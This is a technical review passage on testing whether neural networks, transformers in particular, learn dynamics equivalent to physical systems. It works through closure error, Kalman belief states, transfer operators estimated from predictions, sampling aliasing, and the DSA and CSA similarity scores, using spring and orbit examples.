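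Teoh and colleagues also tested the update rule, g, separately from the transformer. They trained a two-layer transformer with NextLat to track five objects through 12 rearrangements, and it failed when tested on 36. They then took the transformer's vector for the first token and used g to update it one token at a time. This method was more than 95% accurate on 36 rearrangements.

The result is useful to anyone who wants a recurrent model, but it makes it harder to test whether a transformer has the same dynamics as a physical system. The transformer's own vectors follow g on short sequences but stop following it beyond the training length. Even if g turned out to be conjugate to a physical system, the transformer trained alongside it might not be.

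### A planetary transformer that predicts its own changes

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, applied a similar idea to physical trajectories. They trained 12-layer transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits of one planet around a star, with coordinates divided into 7,000 bins. Alongside next-token prediction, a small network M had to predict how the vector for the planet would change from one frame to the next:

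h(t+1) ≈ h(t) + M(h(t), δ(t)),

where δ(t) is the planet's displacement relative to the star. The displacement plays the part of the new token in NextLat. The temporal loss again treats h(t+1) as a fixed target, and the model generates its forecasts without M.

Each model received 32 frames from each of 16 unseen systems and generated the next 128 in closed loop. One version predicted displacements relative to the star. Another also had an adapter that computed distances and relative motions between bodies. The errors below are averages over three training runs, in squared astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The drift is how much angular momentum, which is constant on a true orbit, changed during the forecast.

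| Model | Position error without temporal loss | Position error with it | Drift without it | Drift with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative coordinates | 0.203 | 0.140 | 0.454 | 0.727 |
| With pairwise adapter | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 0.528 |

In each row, one measure improved and the other got worse. The improvement in position error with relative coordinates is uncertain. It appeared in all three original runs but in only three of five after Christou and colleagues added two more, and the 95% interval over test systems just includes zero. The benefit looked larger under harder conditions. The relative model's error fell from 1.63 to 0.76 on strongly elongated orbits (eccentricity 0.75) and from 16.6 to 5.0 on 400-frame forecasts. With the pairwise adapter, the 400-frame error rose from 6.4 to 15.4.

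Christou and colleagues then tested how easily the networks could learn the gravitational force. They attached a new linear output and retrained the whole network on 25 force labels per orbit. Over 16 combinations of planet and sampling rate, the average cosine between predicted and true force directions (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.37 for the relative model and 0.54 with the temporal loss. For the Earth's orbit at the finer sampling rate, an example they chose after seeing the results, the cosine rose from 0.56 to 0.86 with the temporal loss. All the force results come from a single pretraining run.

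When they froze the network and fitted only a linear readout of acceleration, the error was about 99% of the variance with or without the temporal loss. The extra training therefore made forces easier to learn in that run but did not make them linearly readable. None of these scores measures how accurately h(t) and the displacement determine h(t+1), which is the test of whether h is a state.

### Closure error in a frozen model

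That accuracy can be measured in any trained network without changing it. First choose a readout h and record it, together with the measurements, over many trajectories. Then fit a function g on some of the trajectories to predict h(t+1) from h(t) and x(t+1), and evaluate it on the others:

closure error = Σ |h(t+1) − g(h(t), x(t+1))|² / Σ |h(t+1) − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the mean of h. The result is 0 if the readout updates itself exactly and 1 if g does no better than the mean. Splitting the data by trajectory rather than by time step matters, because neighbouring steps of one trajectory are nearly copies of each other. As in NextLat, g must see only the current readout and the new measurement. Teoh and colleagues mention a method by Li and colleagues that predicts the next top-layer features of a frozen language model, but its predictor attends to all earlier features, so its accuracy says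 little about closure.

The spring example shows why the closure error is not enough without a prediction error. The table gives both errors for θ = 60°, as fractions of the variance, using the best possible g and the best possible predictor.

| Readout | Error in predicting x(t+1) | Closure error |
|---|---|---|
| Current position x(t) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Predicted next position p(t) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

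The current position x(t) has no closure error because its next value is the new measurement, which g receives as input, but it leaves out half of the physical state. The predicted position p(t) gives the next position but has a closure error, because updating it requires x(t) as well as the new measurement. Only the pair satisfies both of Teoh and colleagues' conditions, with the update x(t+1) = p(t) and p(t+1) = 2cos(θ)x(t+1) − x(t).

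A small one-step error can also be misleading when the samples are close together in time. The 0.75 is sin²(θ), so at θ = 1° the closure error of p(t) alone drops to 0.0003, which is no better than the error from assuming that p does not change. Anyone who reports a closure error should therefore also report this no-change baseline and apply g many times in a row.

The update rule g can be applied repeatedly in two ways. If it receives true measurements, it may keep correcting its errors, and the error of the incomplete readout can stay at 0.0003 indefinitely. If it receives the predicted positions instead, the missing information causes the error to reach almost twice the variance after 90 steps, a quarter of a period. Teoh and colleagues ran a comparable test on text, using g and the output layer to draft several tokens ahead and the full transformer to check them. After training on two-step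 predictions, the transformer accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens on Wikipedia articles, so the update rule remained useful beyond its training horizon.

The closure error can be large even when the readout contains the state. Suppose h contains x(t), x(t−1) and the measurement noise from five steps ago. The noise does not affect the future, but g cannot predict its next value. One can then measure the error again using only the directions that affect the next several predictions. The error also depends on the scale of the vectors. Near the end of one of Teoh and colleagues' training runs, the raw error of g rose while the transformer accepted more of g's drafts, and they suspect that the vectors had changed in size or shape. Dividing the error by the variance corrects for a change in overall size, but not for a change in shape.

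Low values need caution for another reason, since on clean recordings closure can hold trivially, as a later section explains.

### When the belief includes uncertainty

Real measurements are noisy, and the belief then has to include how uncertain the state is. For the spring with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the belief consists of a best estimate m of position and scaled velocity and a covariance matrix P that describes the uncertainty. That makes five numbers, two for m and three for P, while the physical state has two. Let R be the rotation by θ and H the row vector that picks out the position. The update, known as the Kalman filter, first advances the old belief,

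m⁻ = Rm, P⁻ = RPRᵀ,

and then corrects it with the new measurement:

K = P⁻Hᵀ / (HP⁻Hᵀ + σ²)

m′ = m⁻ + K(x − Hm⁻)

P′ = P⁻ − KHP⁻

In closed loop, the expected position Hm⁻ replaces the measurement x, so the correction to m vanishes and m rotates exactly like the oscillator. Dropping P is therefore a factor map from the belief dynamics onto the physical flow. It is not a conjugacy, because P shrinks with every step and never returns to an earlier value, while an oscillator with θ = 60° returns to its starting state after six steps. (The shrinking is unjustified, since a model's own predictions contain no new information about the spring.) In driven mode, even the factor relation holds only on average, because measurement noise pushes m away from the pure rotation.

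The two systems coincide only where P = 0, meaning no uncertainty remains. So a network that represents beliefs correctly would fail a test for conjugacy on its full state space, and a high-dimensional readout would not be evidence that it represents them incorrectly.

An unknown frequency causes more trouble. Suppose a network was trained on equal numbers of springs with θ = 60° and θ = 120°, and it receives the positions 1, 0, −1, which fit every frequency, as shown earlier. The next position is −1 or 1, so the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0, which is the next position for a spring with θ = 90°. If the network receives this 0 as its next input, it continues from a record that neither spring could have produced. The physical flow can be a factor of the closed loop only for beliefs that have already narrowed to one frequency. A model that samples its next position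 would pick −1 or 1 and could continue as one of the two springs, but its update would be random.

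## Estimating the update from predictions, and passing from a map to a flow

The closure error depends on which activations one chooses as the state. Estimating the update rule from the network's predictions avoids this choice. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (Bao, Lai and Gilpin, 2026) does this for small transformers trained on one system and then used to forecast another. The state is a short delay vector, and the update rule gives probabilities for the next delay vector.

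### A transfer operator from next-token predictions

A rule of this kind is a transfer operator, which maps a probability distribution over states to the distribution one step later. With finitely many states it is a matrix P, where P(i, j) is the probability of going from state i to state j in one step. A row vector p of probabilities becomes pP after one step. A distribution that P leaves unchanged is stationary and has eigenvalue 1. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.98 is a deviation from the stationary distribution that takes about 34 steps to halve. Such slow deviations usually correspond to regions where the system stays for many steps.

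Bao and colleagues took their systems from a large database of differential equations. They recorded only the first coordinate of each system and sorted its values into 100 bins, which served as tokens. Each transformer had two layers with one attention head each, and it predicted the next token from up to 512 past ones. It trained on a single system for 50,000 steps and then received a recording of a system it had never seen. The main experiment covered 100 pairs of systems, with a new transformer for each pair. The transformers forecast the unseen systems better than naive baselines such as predicting the mean. The transformers' error grew with the statistical distance between the two systems (a rank correlation of 0.72 over 500 pairs), so the training system still influenced the forecasts.

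The operator comes from the predictions as follows:

1. Choose a length k and list every distinct run of k tokens in the test recording.
2. For each run, collect all contexts in the recording that end in it.
3. Draw a random sample of these contexts and let the transformer predict the next token for each.
4. Average the predictions within the group.
5. Enter the averages in P. If the next token is x(t+1), the run x(t−k+1), …, x(t) becomes x(t−k+2), …, x(t+1), so each possible next token leads to one new run.
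6. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of P.

For comparison, Bao and colleagues estimated the true system's operator from its full state, most of which the transformer never received. They used Ulam's method, dividing the state space into cells with a clustering algorithm and counting how often a long trajectory passed from one cell to another. The two matrices have different states, but we can still compare their eigenvalues. Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2021) point out in *Maximally predictive states* that transfer operators are invariant under smooth changes of coordinates, and that a good delay vector is such a change.

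The leading eigenvalues closely matched. The stationary distribution and the longest-lived regions of the transformer's operator also resembled the true ones.

### Effective memory and context length

Bao and colleagues used the Lorenz-96 system to find out how much of the past the transformers use. The system is a ring of D coupled variables, and the dimension of its attractor grows roughly in proportion to D, which they varied from 3 to 25. They fitted Markov chains of different orders to each recording and chose the order that best matched the transformer's predictions. This order, the transformer's effective memory, grew linearly with the attractor's dimension, as expected from Takens' theorem. So did a measure of how many independent patterns the attention weights contain. The results are averages over 100 transformers, each trained on a different low-dimensional system. Their weights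 were fixed and they received only one variable, so they must have adapted to the higher dimension from the context.

The error also fell as the context got longer. Suppose a network estimates row i of P by counting transitions. If the context contains N(i) departures from state i, and M(i) successors are possible, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true row is about

(M(i) − 1) / (2N(i)).

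If the system spends a fraction π(i) of its time in a state, that state occurs about Cπ(i) times in C tokens, so the error should fall as 1/C. Across 500 pairs of systems, the error in the transformers' long-run distribution followed this trend. But a state with π(i) = 0.01 occurs only about five times in 512 tokens. With three possible successors, the formula then gives an error of 0.2, which is too large for the approximation behind it to be accurate. When Bao and colleagues retrained the transformers with different context lengths, the next-token error on unseen systems levelled off early as context length increased. They suggest that short runs of tokens already supply the statistics the network needs.

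### What grouping hides

The averaging in step 4 merges contexts that have the same recent tokens but different older ones. Suppose a network perfectly predicts the recording of the spring with θ = 60°, which is 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. If we group contexts by the last position only (k = 1), those ending in 0.5 form one group, and the average gives the two possible next positions, −0.5 and 1, probability 1/2 each.

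The estimated operator is therefore a random walk on four positions, although the spring and the network are both deterministic. Its eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, which are only the real parts of the true eigenvalues. With k = 2, the groups also distinguish whether the position is rising or falling, so the estimate is exact.

The random walk still has the correct stationary distribution, 1/6 for each extreme and 1/3 for each position between them. This always happens when the averages use the true long-run frequencies, so a correct stationary distribution is no evidence that k is large enough. *Bounding the coarse graining error in hidden Markov dynamics*, a 2011 paper on merging states, describes the averaged matrix as the natural choice because it matches the original system started from its stationary distribution.

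*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) cites a theorem by Kemeny and Snell that the grouped process is Markov for every starting distribution if and only if all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. For a transformer in closed loop, the states are full windows of 512 tokens, and two windows with the same ending would have to give the same prediction to meet this condition.

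A network that learns from its context will usually violate this condition. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that a two-layer transformer can compare the last k tokens with every earlier run of k tokens and give more weight to the successors of better matches. Suppose k = 2 and each matching token multiplies the weight by e. If the context contains one exact match followed by A and two half matches (one token of the two) each followed by B, the total weights are 7.4 for A and 5.4 for B, so A gets a probability of 0.58. If A had followed the half matches as well, its probability would be 1, even though both contexts can end in the same two tokens. Bao and colleagues' transformers have only one head per layer, while this construction needs k heads in the first layer, but they too must get their statistics for an unseen system from the older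 tokens.

Grouping also obscures how the network makes its forecasts. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, found that large pretrained forecasting models often look for the earlier stretch that best matches the latest measurements and copy what followed it. A program that only copies in this way outperformed the pretrained models at forecasting 135 chaotic systems. Bao and colleagues consider their transformers' strategy more sophisticated than parroting, but the grouped operator cannot establish that. Over many contexts with the same ending, copying would produce each token about as often as it truly comes next, so the average predictions from copying and from counting past successors would be nearly the same. The individual predictions would differ, because copying puts all the probability on one token while counting can spread it over several.

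### Measuring the leftover memory

Bao and colleagues assume that their delay vectors are long enough for the process to be approximately Markov. We can check this by measuring how far each prediction from step 3 diverges from its group's average. The mean divergence is zero only if the older tokens make no difference to the predictions. For the spring with k = 1, the divergence is one bit for contexts ending in 0.5 or −0.5 and zero for the rest, so the mean is two thirds of a bit.

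If the grouped process is Markov, P² gives the probabilities two steps ahead. *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) describes the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, which compares such extrapolations with direct estimates at several multiples of the time step. Two steps after starting at position 1, the random walk is back there half the time, whereas the spring is always at −0.5.

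Costa and colleagues lengthen the delay vector until adding measurements no longer makes the next step more predictable. For the x coordinate of the Lorenz system, sampled every 0.01 seconds, the uncertainty about the next step dropped sharply and levelled off after about ten measurements, when it matched the uncertainty given all three coordinates. With 100 tokens, however, long runs soon become too rare to average over. Bao and colleagues used k = 2 when relating the transformers' errors to the distance between systems, because limited data made larger k less accurate.

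Besides memory, *Markov state models revisited* (2026) warns of another source of error, the wrong mix of states within a group. Bao and colleagues' contexts come from the true recording, so their operator describes the network in driven mode. In closed loop, the network's own predictions gradually fill the context. Different older tokens may then precede a given run, which can change the averages even though the weights stay the same.

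### Maps that belong to no flow

The estimated operator and the window map both advance the system by one sampling interval. If a network has learned the physical flow, the one-interval map must also have roots, which are maps that advance the system by half an interval, a third, and so on. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for a Self-Diffeomorphism of a Smooth Manifold* (2021) proves that a smooth, invertible map of a closed space belongs to a flow if and only if it has a consistent family of smooth roots.

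Many maps have no such family. A flow can run backwards, so non-invertible maps, such as the logistic map and the three-delay window map with r = 0, belong to no flow. Some invertible maps also belong to no flow. At θ = 60°, training with a little noise favours r ≈ −2/3, which makes the defect change sign at every step. In a flow, the defect would have to pass through zero to change sign. But windows with zero defect are the only ones whose past and future both stay bounded, so a flow could never carry a window out of that set, and the defect would stay at zero. The noise-trained map therefore belongs to no flow on the full window space, while the explosive map with r = 2 belongs to one. On the plane of true recordings, both maps are the spring's rotation, which belongs to a flow.

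*Continuous averaging in dynamical systems* gives a more general obstruction. A flow connects the identity to its one-step map through a continuous family of invertible maps, so a map cannot come from a flow if no such family connects it to the identity.

Even a smooth invertible map rarely belongs to a flow. If f is one map of a flow, it commutes with all the others, because advancing by τ and then by Δt gives the same result as advancing by Δt and then by τ. Bonatti, Crovisier and Wilkinson (2007), in *The centralizer of a C1 generic diffeomorphism is trivial*, proved that a generic smooth invertible map of a compact space commutes only with its own powers, so it belongs to no flow on that space. They also note that every such map is the return map of a flow in a space with one more dimension, so anyone claiming that a network's map comes from a flow should specify the space.

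A network trained on a physical flow will probably have small errors that prevent its map from belonging exactly to a flow. *Local density of diffeomorphisms with large centralizers* (2007) shows that near certain maps of a surface, an arbitrarily small change produces a map that belongs to a flow. Measurements of finite accuracy cannot distinguish the two kinds of map, so experiments can hardly determine which kind the network has learned.

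Non-invertibility is easier to detect, and it may be harmless if it occurs far from the states of interest. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) studies the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. Its flow is invertible, but in an Euler approximation with steps of 0.15 time units, every point on the closed orbit had three predecessors instead of one. The two extra predecessors lay off the orbit and were harmless until a parameter change brought the orbit into contact with the curve where the map folds, and the predicted motion became unphysical. Smaller time steps enlarged the invertible region, both for the Euler map and for a neural network trained to imitate it.

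Cui and colleagues can compute how far from a given point a network stays invertible. For a small feed-forward network that had learned the Van der Pol oscillator on states between −3 and 3, that distance, measured from the origin, was 3.08 in each coordinate, which covers the whole training region.

### Several flows for one map

A map that belongs to a flow may belong to more than one flow. Duthé and colleagues sampled their stiff spring 25 times a second. Without damping, its sampled positions would have matched those of two much stiffer springs if all three were released from rest at the same position.

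| Frequency | Phase advance per sample | Equivalent advance | Stiffness for a 1 kg mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 Hz | 102.5° | 102.5° | 2,000 N/m |
| 17.88 Hz | 257.5° | −102.5° | 12,600 N/m |
| 32.12 Hz | 462.5° | 102.5° | 40,700 N/m |

A transformer trained on any of these recordings would receive the same numbers, as with the springs that advance by 60° and 300° per step, so nobody could tell from its weights which spring produced them. The sampled maps are also conjugate, since each is a rotation by 102.5° in one direction or the other. So even if a network has learned exactly the right map, nobody can tell from that map which flow is right.

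This ambiguity, known as system aliasing, can occur without a steady oscillation. *A Sampling Theorem for Exact Identification of Continuous-time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Zeng, Yue et al., 2022) gives the example of a rotating rod photographed at regular intervals. If the rod turns clockwise by 240° between photographs, the photographs look the same as if it had turned counterclockwise by 120°. This is true even if the rod also grows longer as it turns.

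For a linear flow, recovering the motion between samples means taking a logarithm. An eigenvalue λ of the one-step map gives the continuous rate

Λ = (ln|λ| + i(arg λ + 2πj)) / Δt,

where j can be any integer. The decay rate is unique, but the frequency is known only up to multiples of 1/Δt. Yue, Thunberg and Gonçalves (2016), in *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification*, show that a map with distinct eigenvalues has countably many logarithms of this form. (For a real system, complex eigenvalues must shift in conjugate pairs.)

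Requiring more than two samples per period, as before, bounds the frequency at 12.5 Hz and leaves only the 7.12 Hz spring. With a 1 kg mass, this means assuming a stiffness below about 6,170 N/m. That assumption has to come from knowledge of the physics, because it can't be inferred from the samples. A looser bound of 20 Hz would leave two candidates. Yue and colleagues prove that a bound on the size of the rate matrix leaves finitely many candidates, and they propose choosing the one with the fewest direct connections between variables. Zeng and colleagues extend the frequency condition to nonlinear systems through the Koopman operator, which moves functions of the state. The imaginary parts of the operator's continuous-time spectrum determine the limit.

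Another sampling interval helps only if it adds new information, so taking every second sample from an existing recording doesn't help. Sampling 50 times a second rules out 17.88 and 32.12 Hz, leaving 42.88 Hz as the nearest alternative. Combining separate recordings at 25 and 30 samples a second works better than using either alone, because the lowest false frequency that fits both is 142.88 Hz. A velocity sensor would also distinguish the three springs at the original rate, because a faster oscillation has a higher peak speed at the same amplitude.

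A transformer trained at one fixed interval defines no motion between samples, so any flow attributed to it depends on the analyst's choice of logarithm. Some models receive the length of the time step as an input. Duthé and colleagues mention Poseidon, a transformer for fluid dynamics whose training uses the fact that the maps of a flow compose. With such a model, one can check whether two steps of Δt give the same result as one step of 2Δt. All three springs would pass this check at 25 samples a second, so the model's predictions must also match measurements over a shorter interval, such as half a step.

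## Scores that estimate whether two dynamics are conjugate

Showing directly that two systems are conjugate requires finding the change of coordinates h among infinitely many candidates. Researchers who compare brains and artificial networks have developed scores that narrow this search. To compute a score, they fit a matrix to the recorded states of each system and measure how far apart the two matrices are.

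### A Koopman matrix from recorded states

The matrix approximates the Koopman operator, which acts on functions of the state, whereas a transfer operator acts on probability distributions. For a map f, the Koopman operator turns a function u(s) into u(f(s)), the value of u one step later. This operation is linear in u even if f is nonlinear. For f(x) = 0.5x, the operator multiplies the function x by 0.5 and the function x² by 0.25. A function that the operator only multiplies by a number is an eigenfunction, and the number is its eigenvalue.

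A conjugacy preserves these eigenvalues. If v is an eigenfunction of g with eigenvalue λ, then v(h(s)) is an eigenfunction of f with the same eigenvalue:

v(h(f(s))) = v(g(h(s))) = λ v(h(s)).

The operator acts on infinitely many functions, so a computer needs a finite list of them, Φ(s). A least-squares fit then gives the matrix F that best satisfies Φ(f(s)) ≈ FΦ(s). The list can be a fixed dictionary of sines or polynomials. For recorded data, the usual choice is delays:

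1. Stack successive measurements into delay vectors.
2. Keep the few combinations of their entries that vary most, and rescale each to the same variance. This is called whitening, and the number of combinations is the rank.
3. Fit the matrix that best takes each rescaled vector to the next one.

For the frictionless spring with two delays, the matrix before whitening is (2cos(θ), −1; 1, 0), where the semicolon separates the rows. This is the recurrence in matrix form, and its eigenvalues are cos(θ) ± i sin(θ). Recording position and scaled velocity instead gives a rotation matrix. At θ = 60°, the two matrices have Frobenius norms (square roots of the sums of squared entries) of 1.73 and 1.41. After whitening over whole cycles, both matrices are rotations by 60°.

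### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

The best-known score is Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced for recurrent networks. The distance between two Koopman matrices A and B of equal size is

d(A, B) = min ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖, taken over all orthogonal matrices C.

An orthogonal matrix C is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and CBC⁻¹ is B written in the new coordinates. An angular version of the score treats each matrix as one long vector and measures the angle between A and CBC⁻¹.

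Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. Earlier work had found that such networks share the same arrangement of eight stable fixed points, whatever their architecture. A method that compares the shapes of the activity separated the networks by architecture. A classifier using DSA distances identified the architecture barely better than chance, as expected if the dynamics are the same.

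In another test, the angular distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 as a network whose stable states form a ring was smoothly deformed. Comparing a ring with a line gave a distance close to π/2.

The method needs a rank, and the search for C is slow. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. It estimates each system's rank by keeping only singular values above a multiple of their median, a threshold from random matrix theory, and uses the larger of the two ranks. On 128 measurements mixed from the three coordinates of the Lorenz system, this rule recovered a rank of three even with moderate noise. The paper also offers three faster ways to search for C, one of which replaces the strict orthogonality requirement with a penalty. The faster version minimises the same quantity as the original, so it has the same weaknesses.

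### When orthogonal alignment gives the wrong answer

Consider the matrices

F = (0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) and G = (0.9, 1; 0, 0.5).

F and G are conjugate because PF = GP for the invertible matrix P = (1, −2.5; 0, 1). But P is not orthogonal, and DSA allows only orthogonal changes of coordinates, which preserve a matrix's Frobenius norm. The norms of F and G are about 1.03 and 1.44, so the DSA distance between them must exceed 0.40, and it is in fact 0.85. The matrix (1.01, 0; 0, 0.5) is only 0.11 away from F, even though its motion grows without limit while that of F dies out.

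Whitening would remove the difference between F and G if the two recordings covered corresponding states, because whitened versions of linearly related data differ only by an orthogonal matrix. If the recordings cover different states, whitening can create a difference where none exists. Suppose we record F twice from different starting states, and its two coordinates are uncorrelated in the first recording but have a correlation of 0.93 in the second. Whitening leaves the matrix from the first recording essentially unchanged and turns the matrix from the second into a rotated copy of G. The computed distance between F and itself is then 0.85.

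Ostrow and colleagues note that C can range over all invertible matrices if one only wants to identify conjugacy. This brings the distance between F and G to zero but causes another error. A particle moving at constant velocity has the update matrix B = (1, 1; 0, 1), because each step adds the velocity to the position. Let A be the identity matrix, under which nothing moves. If C shrinks the position coordinate by a factor ε, then CBC⁻¹ = (1, ε; 0, 1), which approaches A as ε goes to zero, so the distance between a moving particle and a frozen one is zero. If A and B are exchanged, the distance is 1, so the score also depends on the order of the two systems.

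Orthogonal alignment can also match systems that are not conjugate. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, prove this with Bernoulli shifts. A state of such a system is a sequence of random symbols that is endless in both directions, and the update moves the sequence along by one place. One system uses two symbols and the other three. (Each state also carries a binary label that never changes.)

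The Koopman operator turns a function of the symbols at places 3 and 7 into the same function of the symbols at places 4 and 8. Apart from functions that the operator leaves unchanged, one can choose basis functions that form endless chains, where the operator maps each function to the next. Both systems have a countably infinite number of chains, so an orthogonal map can pair them up and align the two operators exactly. But the systems are not conjugate, because a conjugacy would have to match the states that return after n steps one to one, and the first system has 2 · 2ⁿ such states while the second has 2 · 3ⁿ.

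Simple deterministic maps cause the same problem in finite matrices. On the interval from −1 to 1, the map x → 2x² − 1 has two fixed points and x → 4x³ − 3x has three, so they are not conjugate. In a typical long recording of either map, however, measurements at different times are uncorrelated, so the best linear forecast of the next value from the delays is always zero. Both fitted matrices just shift the delay vector by one place and fill the gap with a zero, so their DSA distance is zero if we keep all the delays.

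### Alignments that come from a change of coordinates

Godara and colleagues propose Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), which permits only alignments that some change of coordinates produces. Let Φ and Ψ be the lists of functions for the two systems, and F and G their Koopman matrices. If h is a conjugacy and a matrix P satisfies Ψ(h(s)) = PΦ(s), then

PFΦ(s) = PΦ(f(s)) = Ψ(h(f(s))) = Ψ(g(h(s))) = GPΦ(s),

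and so PF = GP. The method works backwards from this equation. It takes a family of candidate maps h with an adjustable parameter a. For each candidate, a least-squares fit over sample states gives the matrix P(a) that best satisfies Ψ(h(s)) ≈ P(a)Φ(s). The score is

min ‖P(a)F − GP(a)‖ / ‖P(a)‖, taken over all a.

P(a) does not have to be orthogonal or even square. For the matrices F and G above, the linear candidate h(s) = Ps gives a score of zero.

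Godara and colleagues tested both methods on the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), at ten values of k from 2 to 4. They computed the distances between all pairs of maps, then relabelled the states of one copy with h(x) = x + a sin(πx). Relabelling doesn't change the dynamics, so the pattern of distances should stay the same. As a rose to 0.30, the correlation between the old and new distances stayed close to 1 for CSA and fell below 0.5 for DSA. CSA also recovered the value of a. A second experiment kept the maps the same, but one set of matrices used sines and cosines and the other polynomials. The correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

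The candidate family contained the true map in every experiment. Godara and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to isolate the mathematical issue, not provide an automated method. The results show that CSA can identify the true map when it is among the candidates, but not how CSA behaves when it is missing.

They also compared the methods on delay vectors. The systems were maps that multiply the distance from a fixed point by 0.5 or 0.8 at each step, each paired with a relabelled copy of itself. In the main comparisons, the CSA distance stayed below about 0.08, while the DSA distance rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 after they divided it by the square root of the rank. For CSA, they evaluated the delays with the known equations of both systems.

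Godara and colleagues omit the whitening in step 2 of DSA, so their version differs slightly from the original. They attribute its large distances to the orthogonality requirement, but the matrices should also have different eigenvalues. With a factor of 0.5, the original measurement approaches its final value as 0.5ᵗ. The relabelled measurement is a nonlinear function of the original and also contains higher powers such as 0.125ᵗ. Allowing C to be any invertible matrix would not remove this difference in eigenvalues.

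The spring shows the same effect. Suppose one sensor reports x and another reports x³. Both carry the same information, because each reading determines the other. At θ = 60°, the record of x has the two eigenvalues of the rotation. The cube of a cosine also contains a cosine of three times the angle, so the record of x³ has an additional eigenvalue of −1. If we compare the whitened matrices at rank three, with a zero for the direction missing from the record of x, the DSA distance is 1, even though both records come from the same spring.

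CSA is also harder to apply to a transformer because its candidate maps are invertible, while the physics is more likely to be only a factor of the network. The same formula could take many-to-one maps, but then the trivial factor, which sends every network state to the spring at rest, would score a perfect zero (provided the list Φ includes a constant). So, as before, the map would also have to preserve the predicted position.

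### How smooth the change of coordinates must be

The maps x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x are conjugate if h only has to be continuous in both directions. Take

h(x) = sign(x) · |x|^p, with p = ln(0.5)/ln(0.9) ≈ 6.58.

Then h(0.9x) = 0.9^p h(x) = 0.5h(x), as required. The map h is invertible, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero. Any other smooth h has the same problem, because differentiating h(0.9x) = 0.5h(x) at zero gives 0.9h′(0) = 0.5h′(0), so h′(0) = 0 and the inverse cannot be differentiable there. The two maps are therefore conjugate by a continuous change of coordinates but not by a smooth one with a smooth inverse.

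In two dimensions, a conjugacy need not preserve the frequency either. In suitable coordinates, one step of a damped spring turns the state by a fixed angle and moves it closer to the origin by a fixed percentage. The stiff and soft springs of Duthé and colleagues turn by about 102° and 51° per sample, and both lose about 1% of their amplitude. A map h can keep each point's distance from the origin but turn the point back by a further 51° for each 1% reduction in that distance. Under h, one step of the stiff spring becomes a turn of 102° − 51° = 51°, which matches the soft spring. This h is continuous and invertible, though it twists infinitely many times around the origin.

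| Requirement on h | What it preserves for a frictionless spring | What it preserves for a damped spring |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible | Whether the motion repeats, and after how many steps | One state stays fixed and no other state ever recurs |
| Continuous in both directions | The phase advance, up to direction | The spring always comes to rest |
| Smooth in both directions | The phase advance, up to direction | The phase advance, up to direction, and the rate of decay |

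The first row matters because the formal definition in *Beyond DSA* requires only that h be invertible, although the paper later refers to continuous maps. Without continuity, two frictionless springs with different frequencies are conjugate if neither spring's motion ever repeats exactly. Both have one resting state and the same infinite number of endless orbits, so we can pair the orbits in any way.

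The contractions by 0.5 and 0.8 in the delay experiment are also conjugate by a continuous map, with p ≈ 3.1. The four logistic maps with k strictly between 2 and 3 are conjugate to one another too, and each settles on a single fixed point in the same alternating way. CSA could not find these conjugacies because the candidates in these experiments were smooth with smooth inverses. Restricting the candidates this way is sensible if rates of decay matter, but the score then measures smooth conjugacy.

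Redman and colleagues write that two maps near a stable fixed point are topologically conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues are equal. The maps x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x are a counterexample unless h must be smooth, as their informal definition requires. The proof that conjugacy preserves eigenvalues still holds, because composing the function x with h gives sign(x)|x|^6.58, which is an eigenfunction of the first map with eigenvalue 0.5. But a dictionary of polynomials does not contain this function, so the choice of dictionary can determine which notion of conjugacy a score measures, even if nobody has chosen one explicitly.

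### Learning the change of coordinates directly

Other methods search for h itself. *DFORM (2024)* describes one for systems in continuous time, where each state s has a velocity f(s). If z = h(s), the chain rule gives z the velocity Dh(s)f(s), where Dh is the matrix of derivatives of h. The method trains an invertible neural network h so that this velocity field matches that of the second system. How well the fields match gives a continuous index of similarity. The first version required both systems to have the same number of dimensions. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment (2025)* used a later version to identify limit cycles in models of neural recordings.

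Unlike a matrix score, a successful search yields an explicit h that others can test on new states. A failed search proves little, since the network may not have found the right map. The method also targets orbital equivalence, in which h must map orbits to orbits but the speed along them may differ. Two frictionless springs of different frequencies are equivalent in this sense because both trace circles in phase space. The method also needs a velocity field, which a transformer trained at one fixed time step does not define.

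In *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) train one "meta-model" to imitate many networks. For each network, they also learn a map from the meta-model's hidden states to that network's hidden states. They don't map in the opposite direction because training could then push the map towards sending every hidden state to zero, leaving the meta-model nothing to imitate. The learned maps need not be invertible, so even a perfect fit would establish only a many-to-one relation between the hidden states.

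### Choices that enter with a transformer

Anyone who wants to compute one of these scores for a transformer first has to decide what to record.

| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Layer and token position | Different vectors contain different parts of the state, and one physical step may take many tokens |
| Number of principal components | The directions that vary most may not be the ones that affect the predictions |
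| Number of delays | Earlier readouts can supply information that the current one lacks |
| Rank | A low rank can drop real frequencies, and a high rank can add spurious ones |
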